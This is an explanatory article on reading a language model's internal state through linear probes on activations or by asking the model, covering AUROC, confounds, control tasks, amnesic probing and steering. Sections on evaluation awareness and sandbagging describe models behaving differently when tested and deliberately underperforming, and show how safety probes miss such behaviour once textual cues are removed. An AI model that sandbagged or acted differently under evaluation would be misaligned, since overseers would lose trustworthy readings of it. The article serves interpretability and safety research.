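# Reading a language model's internal state from its activations or by asking it

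## The two routes and the state they try to read

A language model is a program that continues text. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next word fragment is, and in doing so computes many intermediate numbers that users never see. Interpretability researchers use "internal state" to mean the information in those numbers at a given point in the text. People want to read this state to learn how sure a model is of an answer, or whether a hidden trigger has switched on some harmful behaviour. The AI company Anthropic also asks its models to rate their own sentiment as part of its welfare assessments.

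An observer can try to read a language model's internal state in two ways. One is to apply a probe, usually a small classifier, to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an unaltered text. The other is to add a question to the text and read the model's answer.

An observer might want to know how interested a model is in a conversation, for example after a person has chatted with it for several turns about moving to a new city with few possessions. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, set up this kind of situation 800 times. They gave each of eight models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, 100 ten-turn conversations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the user. They wrote 40 of the 100 topics, including birdsong identification and insurance claim forms, to push the model toward one end of a scale.

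In a second case, with a simpler subject, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had a model issue commands in a small file system to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The opening message gives the lock value of every file. After the model's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not the new value. Anyone who replays the history can work out which files are locked now. The observer wants to know whether the model takes beta.log to be locked.

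### Tokens, layers and the order of reading

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. One run of a text through the whole stack is a forward pass. Layers do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

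$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector as it arrived, the second term is what attention adds, and the third is what a block of ordinary neural-network units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) adds after seeing the attention result $h'_\ell$. The vector at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) lays out, the model's output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into next-token probabilities. Software picks a token from these, appends it, and the process repeats.

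The MLP block works on each position separately. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current models, only attention moves information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026) builds its analysis on this fact. (Hybrid models replace some attention layers with other kinds that also carry information across positions.) Attention works in one direction, because the model gives every later position a weight of zero. In the five tokens "The", "file", "is", "locked", "?", the computation at "The" can use only that token, the computation at "locked" can use the first four, and only the computation at the question mark can use all five. So the activation at "locked" is the same whether the fifth token is a question mark, a full stop, or absent.

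Because of this property, causal attention, the activations at the end of a model's reply cannot depend on a question that comes afterwards. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) rely on this to investigate whether a model has assessed its answer before anyone requests a confidence rating. They also point out that giving a model its own earlier answer as input produces the same activations as when it first wrote that answer. An observer with the same weights can therefore take the reading later, from a transcript. In practice the weights are not always quite the same. Martorell and Bianchi generated nearly all their conversations through an online service, then measured them on local copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight. They note that the compression could affect both the probes and the ratings.

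Causal attention also saves computation. At each layer, a token produces a key and a value. Later tokens are matched against the key and receive the value in proportion to the match. Since later text cannot change the key or the value, software stores both in a key-value cache. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces the work for each new token from order $T^2$ to order $T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. An observer who has the cache for a long conversation can add a question to a copy, process only the new tokens, and then discard the copy so that the question never enters the real conversation.

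### What goes in and what comes out

A passive probe computes a number from the activations of an unmodified forward pass. The probe for interest is a direction $v$ in activation space, which Martorell and Bianchi found by comparing replies the model wrote when told to act bored with replies it wrote when told to act interested. The score at a token is the dot product $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the activation at that token, and the reading for a turn is the average score over the tokens in the model's reply. Nobody has mentioned interest at that point, and the model writes nothing in response to the measurement.

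Verbal questioning takes in the conversation plus a question and returns an answer. Martorell and Bianchi added a user message asking the model to rate "how interested you are in this conversation right now, from 0 to 9". They did not take the digit the model would write. They took the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability $p(i)$ that the model gave to each:

$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i)$$

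In the conversation about the move, a similar question about happiness put to LLaMA 3.1 8B yields the answer 5 and a weighted rating of 5.29. For the file, Mouseli and Moayedi appended "Is f currently locked?" (with the file's name for f) together with the start of an answer, "f is currently", and computed

$$s_f = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked})$$

for the next word. A positive value means that the model favours "locked". In both cases the number comes from a forward pass that includes the question, so the activations behind it are not the ones that a passive probe reads.

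The two routes require different kinds of access. A probe needs the model's weights, or at least a server that returns activations, so people outside the company can't probe a closed model. It usually also needs labelled examples, which are texts for which someone has already judged whether the state is present. Once the probe is built, each reading takes almost no extra computation. Questioning requires only the ability to send and receive text, with no training or labels, and it works for anything that can be put into words. But every question adds tokens for the model to process. Asking four questions per turn over 800 conversations produced 32,000 answers.

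Some versions of questioning fall between the two routes because they use the probabilities of the answer tokens, which most deployed models do not expose, as Kumaran and colleagues note. Using only the written digit loses some information. The rating of interest weighted by token probabilities correlated at 0.39 with the probe score taken at the token where the answer begins. The correlation fell to 0.28 with the single most likely digit and 0.23 with a digit sampled in the ordinary way.

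### Scoring a readout

Both routes produce a score on an arbitrary scale, so a value of 0.4 for $s_f$ means little until it is compared with the scores of other files. The usual measure of how well such scores separate two groups is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

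Suppose three locked files score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and two unlocked files score 0.1 and −1.5. Of the six pairs of a locked and an unlocked file, the locked file scores higher in five, all but the pair of −0.3 and 0.1, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well under 0.5 means that the scores carry information but tend to rank unlocked files above locked ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so if all five scores were 5 lower, it would still be 0.83, even though the model would answer "unlocked" for every file.

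When Qwen3-8B answered without writing out any reasoning first, Mouseli and Moayedi measured an AUROC of 0.99 for files whose last written lock value was still current. The AUROC fell to 0.28 for files whose written value was out of date because the lock had since flipped an odd number of times, and the answers leaned toward the old value. These answers may misreport the model's state, or they may accurately report a state that is itself out of date, so the low score doesn't establish that questioning is a bad way to find out what the model takes to be true after a flip.

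### Three senses of "internal state"

Reading a model's state is difficult partly because "state" can mean information that an observer can decode, information that the model uses, or the answer the model would give if asked, and these three can differ.

A probe finds decodable information. Barez and colleagues stress that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, so a successful probe shows only that the information is there. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews work in which probes recovered grammatical structure, facts, and even the correct answer when the model had given a made-up one, and it concludes that the residual stream holds more information than the next-token predictions reveal.

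Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires changing the information and seeing whether the output changes, or at least checking the output against it. In the file task, without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last stated value was "locked" and no flip had followed. On a separate set of saved prompts, the model's answers about such unchanged files were nearly perfect. So the model could correctly answer that a file was locked, but it still moved or deleted such files.

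Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar with gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where the model must fetch a key to open a door. Probes on activations from before the model began to reason recovered whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on states not seen in training. The result for the key is less impressive because the prompt states whether the model has it. Three failures chosen as illustrations are more telling. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but chose that direction anyway. The reports and actions came from separate forward passes, so the report was never in the context when the model acted.

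An observer can decode information that a model loses only at the last step, when it picks the answer with the higher score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example that also applies to the file. Let $Z$ be 1 if the file is locked and 0 if not, with equal probability. Suppose the model's score for "unlocked" is always 0 and its score for "locked" is $Z - 2$. The score for "locked" is then either −1 or −2, so the model always says "unlocked" and is right half the time. But an observer who sees both scores can always tell whether the file is locked, and the difference between the scores has an AUROC of 1.

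A model's self-reports need a further check. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that match what the model does and arise from the process they describe. A report can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a model might say that it avoids locked files, copying what assistants say in its training text, and be right by coincidence.

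### Substitutes for a ground truth

For most internal states, nobody has an independent record to check a reading against, so researchers use substitutes. No instrument measures how interested LLaMA was in the move, and replaying the file history shows which files are locked, which is a fact about the file system, not the model.

Researchers most often check a readout against known facts, assuming that a model with good evidence that a statement is true registers it as true. This assumption can fail, as the flipped locks show, and it can also hide what a probe picks up. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may follow how likely or coherent a statement sounds. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate where one expects the model to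 be right, consistent under rephrasing, the same across subject areas, and a guide to what the model outputs. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, had no known fact to check against because they were studying whether models are conscious. They instead tested whether a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones agrees with what the model says about itself.

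Another substitute is to induce a known state. Experimenters add the vector for a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects anything. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes detect the addition. To test their probes, Martorell and Bianchi instead told the model to respond "in the happiest way possible", deleted the instruction, and checked whether the probe score on the reply rose. An induced state may not resemble one that arises on its own. A reply written to sound happy also contains happy words, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes might measure expressed affect.

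The third substitute is later behaviour. It gives little evidence of whether an assistant is interested, since one that has learned to be attentive will ask follow-up questions whether or not it is, but it does help explain the stale answers about files. Mouseli and Moayedi built 122 pairs of histories that differ only in whether a file starts locked or unlocked, with the lock value flipping once before the decision. Acting without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 of the histories where it was now locked and in 4 of those where it was now unlocked. Its actions, like its answers, tended to follow the old value. This supports the interpretation that the answers report an outdated internal state fairly accurately, though 21 moves in 244 histories is weak evidence.

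## Building a passive probe and establishing what it measures

### From contrast prompts to a score

To build a passive probe, researchers usually collect some texts in which the state of interest is present and some in which it is absent, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups and score new text by its activations along that direction.

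Evaluation awareness, or whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, is a much-studied example. It matters because safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for it in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one of their contrast prompts, a user asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation and offers the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The two copies of the prompt differ only in the final answer, A or B, so topic and length cannot separate the two groups.

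The examples can also come from the model under study. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a named emotion. They collected 12 stories for each pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, about 205,000 in total. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Features unrelated to emotion still affected some of the scores, so they also found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text, enough to account for half the variance, and removed these from each emotion's direction.

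Nobody knows in advance which layer to use, and researchers usually try many. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and kept the best layer for each set. Of these six probes, the two best came from layers 23 and 24, with AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.829, and the weakest came from layer 71, with 0.642. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two thirds of the way through their model.

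The choice of token also matters. EleutherAI's *attention probes* describes the usual options, which are to score every token separately, the average activation across the text, or the activation at the last token. Averaging dilutes a state that appears only briefly, while the activation at the last token may mostly reflect preparation for what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion may not be apparent before then.

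There are two common ways to find the direction. The simpler is the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ is the average activation over the positive examples and $\mu_-$ the average over the negative ones, the direction and the score of a new activation $h$ are

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad s(h) = h \cdot v$$

A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, $t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\cdot v$. An activation that scores above $t$ counts as positive.

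The other method, logistic regression, learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn an activation into a probability,

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and chooses them to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights. It is there because activations have thousands of dimensions, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions, some direction will separate almost any labelling of them, even a meaningless one.

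Logistic regression gives less weight to a dimension along which both groups vary a lot. The difference of means ignores this variation, but it has much less freedom to fit quirks of individual examples.

A probe needs a threshold to work as a yes-or-no detector. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of test prompts flagged plus the share of ordinary prompts not flagged, and they used it for every other dataset.

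### A probe that follows the wrong feature

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for how interested a reply is and one for how formal it is. The interested replies in a training set average (2, 1) and the bored ones average (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the halfway score is 1. This probe measures interest, and formality doesn't affect its score.

Suppose the person who wrote the examples made the interested replies more formal without noticing. The averages become (2, 3) and (0, 1). The difference is (2, 2), the direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the halfway point (1, 2) scores $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. A very formal, bored reply at (0.2, 4) scores $4.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.97$, so the probe classifies it as interested. A casual, interested reply at (2, 0.5) scores 1.77, so the probe classifies it as bored.

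Neither the training results nor a test on held-out examples would reveal the mistake, because the interested replies are the formal ones in both sets. Logistic regression finds the same direction if the examples scatter equally in both dimensions. Adding formal bored replies and casual interested ones fixes the problem. If the added replies make up half of each group, and average (0, 3) for bored and (2, 1) for interested, the overall averages become (0, 2) for bored and (2, 2) for interested. The direction then returns to (1, 0), and the formal bored reply scores 0.2.

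Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this failure in real activations, though there it was caused by layout. Researchers often train evaluation-awareness probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, so layout correlates with purpose. Devbunova trained a logistic regression probe on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts matched for length, and then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ordinary chat requests in benchmark layouts. The probe classed 94.5% of these rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of a set of conversational test items. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

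Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose. It misclassed only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. Crossing a feature with the label rules out only that feature, here layout, as an explanation for the probe's accuracy. The training and test examples came from the same four sources, with all the conversational test items from one dataset and all the rewritten requests from DeepSeek-V3, so the new probe could have learned to recognise the sources. It also classed all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use, although both are benchmarks of harmful requests and their prompts are therefore evaluations.

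Researchers can also overstate the case against a probe. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance once the researchers statistically removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. However, each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so knowing the source meant knowing the label. Removing the effect of source would have brought accuracy down to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning, so those three benchmarks can't settle whether it does.

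### One contrast in 36 wordings

Even without an obvious confound such as layout, researchers have to choose the wording of the contrast prompts, and they rarely report that choice next to the final number. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording matters, again for evaluation awareness. Two research groups had used the same basic method and reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models have more evaluation awareness.

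Noël wrote six introductions that tell a model it is being evaluated, including one that describes a trial with supervisors watching live, and six that tell it that it is in ordinary use, such as in a private chat, in a production service answering requests from an app, or as an agent midway through a job. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary one gives 36 framings of the same contrast. Noël placed identical task text after every introduction, built a difference-of-means direction for each framing in each model, and tested the directions on 400 separate prompts labelled as tests or ordinary use. Each model's score was the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the layer where that distance was largest.

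The main comparison used four sizes of the model Qwen2.5. With the live-supervision introduction on one side of the contrast, changing the other side reversed the conclusion:

| Ordinary-use introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
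| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the test prompts into random halves and computed the trend for every framing on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts. Each framing therefore produces a fairly stable trend, and a researcher who chose only one framing would see its trend replicate on new test prompts.

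The directions also differed. Noël compared them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two directions built from the same framing, using separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions built from different framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the framings do share something. All the directions shared about 27% of their variance. Most of the rest was specific to one evaluation introduction or one ordinary-use introduction.

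Noël then divided up the variance in the scores and found that differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that different framings rank the models differently. In the table, the 7B model comes first with one introduction and last with another. To work out what would help, Noël used a formula from the theory of psychological testing. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a ranking of models is

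$$R = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{P}{n} + \dfrac{U}{k\,n}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance due to the model, $F$ the variance from models reacting differently to framings, $P$ the variance from models reacting differently to test prompts, and $U$ the remaining variance. More test prompts shrink only the terms divided by $n$. With one framing and one block, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. A common standard is 0.80, which about nine framings would reach if the models differed as much as published scores suggest.

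The main figures cover only one concept in four small open models from one family. Noël repeated the analysis on two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, including models of up to 32 billion parameters. Both signs appeared again, but the model accounted for more of the variance, 2.3% to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Noël limits the claim to the measuring method and takes no position on whether models represent being evaluated.

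These results matter less for comparing two conversations in one model than for ranking models, because the model and the probe stay the same. The low cosine is still a concern, since two probes for the same concept may rank the conversations differently. Building several probes from different framings and reporting every score would reveal such disagreements, but it would not reveal the effect of anything all the framings have in common. All six of Noël's evaluation introductions explicitly mention testing or supervision, so what their directions share could reflect the topic of the text, whether or not the model treats itself as under test.

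### Checking the probe against the text

Sometimes the text alone is enough to tell whether a prompt is a test, and this is easy to check. Nguyen and colleagues compared their chosen probe, which had an AUROC of 0.816, with prompt length, which reached 0.584, and a count of special characters, which reached 0.598. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. Noël used the same source of test prompts and trained a classifier on word counts, which reached 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choice" and "would" with tests, and "write" and "message" with ordinary requests.

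This comparison gives the word-count classifier an advantage, because it was trained on labels from the test set and the probe was not. It also doesn't show that the probe relied on those words. But when word counts separate the two groups almost perfectly, a probe's good AUROC on those groups is weak evidence that it has found anything deeper than word choice.

Choosing the best layer also inflates a score. Nguyen and colleagues reported that random directions reached only 0.517, but they tested these at the layer they had already chosen for the probe based on results on the same test set. Noël randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive in a published set of contrast pairs, built the direction as usual, and then chose the best layer for this meaningless direction. Across four models and two prompt formats, such directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published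 scores. Correcting for layer choice does not always overturn a result. Another group had found that scores rise with model size, and when Noël corrected that finding only for layer choice, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

Safety researchers hope that probes will catch behaviour that the text does not reveal. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this on three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The probes worked well when the input included text that described the behaviour, such as a system prompt ordering it or written reasoning that mentioned it. Filtering out that text lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. The probes' AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

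With an AUROC of 0.51, the sandbagging probe did about as well as guessing on the models where a probe was most needed, since anyone reading the transcript could have caught the other cases. These models may still have had an internal state to find. Their training may have produced sandbagging in a different way from an instruction in a prompt, and the state may lie along a direction that the probe never learned.

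Deleting highly predictive words can distort a probe's scores as well as remove information. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after such words were deleted. If the probes had only lost their cue, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that malicious prompts scored lower than harmless ones almost every time, so the deletions must also have pushed the scores in the wrong direction.

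Another way to test a probe is to change a text's meaning while keeping its words almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. The score for "terrified" did not differ systematically between the two versions in the early layers, but in the later layers it was clearly higher for the dangerous dose. Neither version contains frightening words, so a probe that only detected such words would not have shown this difference. Such tests cover only the few situations that someone thinks to write. This one also doesn't show whether the score reflects the model's own state or its reading of the user's situation, because the user is the one in danger.

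### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University devised a check for this when researchers were using probes to find grammar in language models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on those. "Table" might get tag 12 in every sentence and "run" tag 31. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

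$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at predicting the real tags, but more than 21 points better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

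Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come partly from how easily a probe can identify individual words there.

Results like these are one reason most people who want to read a model's state use linear probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, also gives the opposite argument, that estimating how much information the activations hold about something requires the most powerful probe available. The two arguments largely address different questions. A powerful probe shows what an observer could work out from the activations, though it may do some of the working out itself, while a linear probe shows what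 is already there in a simple form.

A linear probe can fail because of how its labels are defined. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, researchers at first needed non-linear probes to recover which squares held black or white pieces. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move.

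Control tasks have limits. Belinkov notes that the original version suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, just 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The activations contain each word's identity, which alone determines its random tag, so a good score on the control task may partly reflect what is in the activations.

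Researchers have since adapted the idea to longer texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

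None of this protects against the formality mistake. Control tasks detect probes that memorise labels instead of reading a property from the activations. A probe that tracks formality would pass easily, because formality really is in the activations. To find out whether a probe tracks the wrong property, one needs to test it on new texts in which that property and the intended one are not correlated.

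### Decodable information and used information

Even a probe that finds the right property may be detecting information that the model doesn't use, a problem Barez and colleagues warn about. According to Belinkov, this can happen because researchers train the probe after the model, so the probe's success depends only on the activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them. He describes an experiment in which he, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, yet probes could still recover it from the activations.

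To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and projected its direction out of the activations. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

which has no component along $w$. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe could do clearly better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and checked how often it still predicted the right word. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

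| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, helped by the fact that the words were visible in this version of the experiment. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced it severely, and far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy on a property was almost unrelated to how much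 BERT's accuracy fell when that property was removed, although six properties are too few to establish that there is no relationship.

The method has weaknesses of its own. Removing grammatical role meant removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, which destroys almost everything, and removing as many at random did nearly as much harm. Projection removes only what a linear probe can find. The method also tests only one place in the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The results also depend on the task. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

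Steering, the opposite test, adds a probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction at the tokens naming an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion's score had predicted the ratings before steering. This is good evidence that the model's choices depend on something along these directions.

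The evaluation-awareness probe of Nguyen and colleagues did worse. They told their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then steered with the probe's direction to see whether accuracy would recover. Steering restored less than 5% of the loss at every strength, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested real deployment restored 83%. The probe distinguished tests from ordinary use reasonably well, but steering with its direction barely affected the behaviour that depended on that distinction. Since they tried only four strengths, this doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction.

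A successful steering test also needs controls. Nguyen and colleagues also steered with features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool for breaking activations into components, had found in the same model. The best relevant feature restored 25% of the lost accuracy, but a feature for Japanese emoticons and cute text, which has no apparent connection to testing, restored almost 22%. Steering also cannot show which property in a mixed direction caused a change in the model's behaviour. In the two-dimensional example, adding $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ makes a reply both more interested and more formal.

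### Whose state a probe reads

Even if an emotion probe passes all these tests, so that it follows the emotion and the model uses what the probe finds, its score may still not describe the assistant. A language model predicts text by and about many people, so it has to keep track of what each of them feels.

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly assigned emotion. For each emotion, they built four directions: the human's emotion at the human's tokens and at the assistant's tokens, and the assistant's emotion at each. The direction for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn was very similar to the one for the human's emotion during the human's turn. Both were nearly at right angles to the directions for the other speaker's emotion. So the model distinguishes the present speaker from the other speaker, but it has no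 separate set of emotion directions for the assistant. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same directions. Directions built from stories about fictional characters also resembled the present-speaker ones.

The scores also change from moment to moment. When a user announces that they have lost their job after fifteen years, the score for "loving" is higher at the token just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Across a set of such prompts, chosen so that the user's emotion would differ from that of a suitable reply, the correlation between scores at those two points was only 0.11. Scores just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply. The probe tracks the emotion relevant to the text that the model is processing or about to write. The same could be true of Martorell and Bianchi's probe for interest.

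Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read regardless of what the speaker was talking about. They wrote dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but hides it, discusses a neutral topic, writes a story or talks about other people. They also included dialogues in which the character shows the emotion. They then trained a logistic regression probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time for neutral topics, compared with 7% for guessing.

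The probe did well on the test dialogues, but when the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the scores were low throughout and the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which the test dialogues shared because they came from the same source.

The failure does not rule out a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may hold one in a non-linear form, or in the keys and values stored at earlier tokens, from which attention can retrieve it when needed. If the state is in the keys and values, a passive probe at an ordinary token could miss it, and a question about the character's feelings might cause the model to retrieve it.

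## How a model computes its answer to a question about its state

When asked about its state, a model might retrieve something it had already computed or work out an answer on the spot. The difference matters to anyone who uses the answer as a measurement, because a state that the model works out on the spot did not exist before the question. Researchers have traced how the answer forms when a model is asked how confident it is and when it is asked which files are locked. In both cases, they scored the answer from the model's output at a single token.

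### From token scores to a number

The score $z_i$ that the output matrix gives to token $i$ is called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the score $s_f$ for the yes-or-no question about a lock, the denominator is the same for both words and cancels, which leaves the difference between two logits:

$$s_f = \log p(\text{locked}) - \log p(\text{unlocked}) = z_{\text{locked}} - z_{\text{unlocked}}$$

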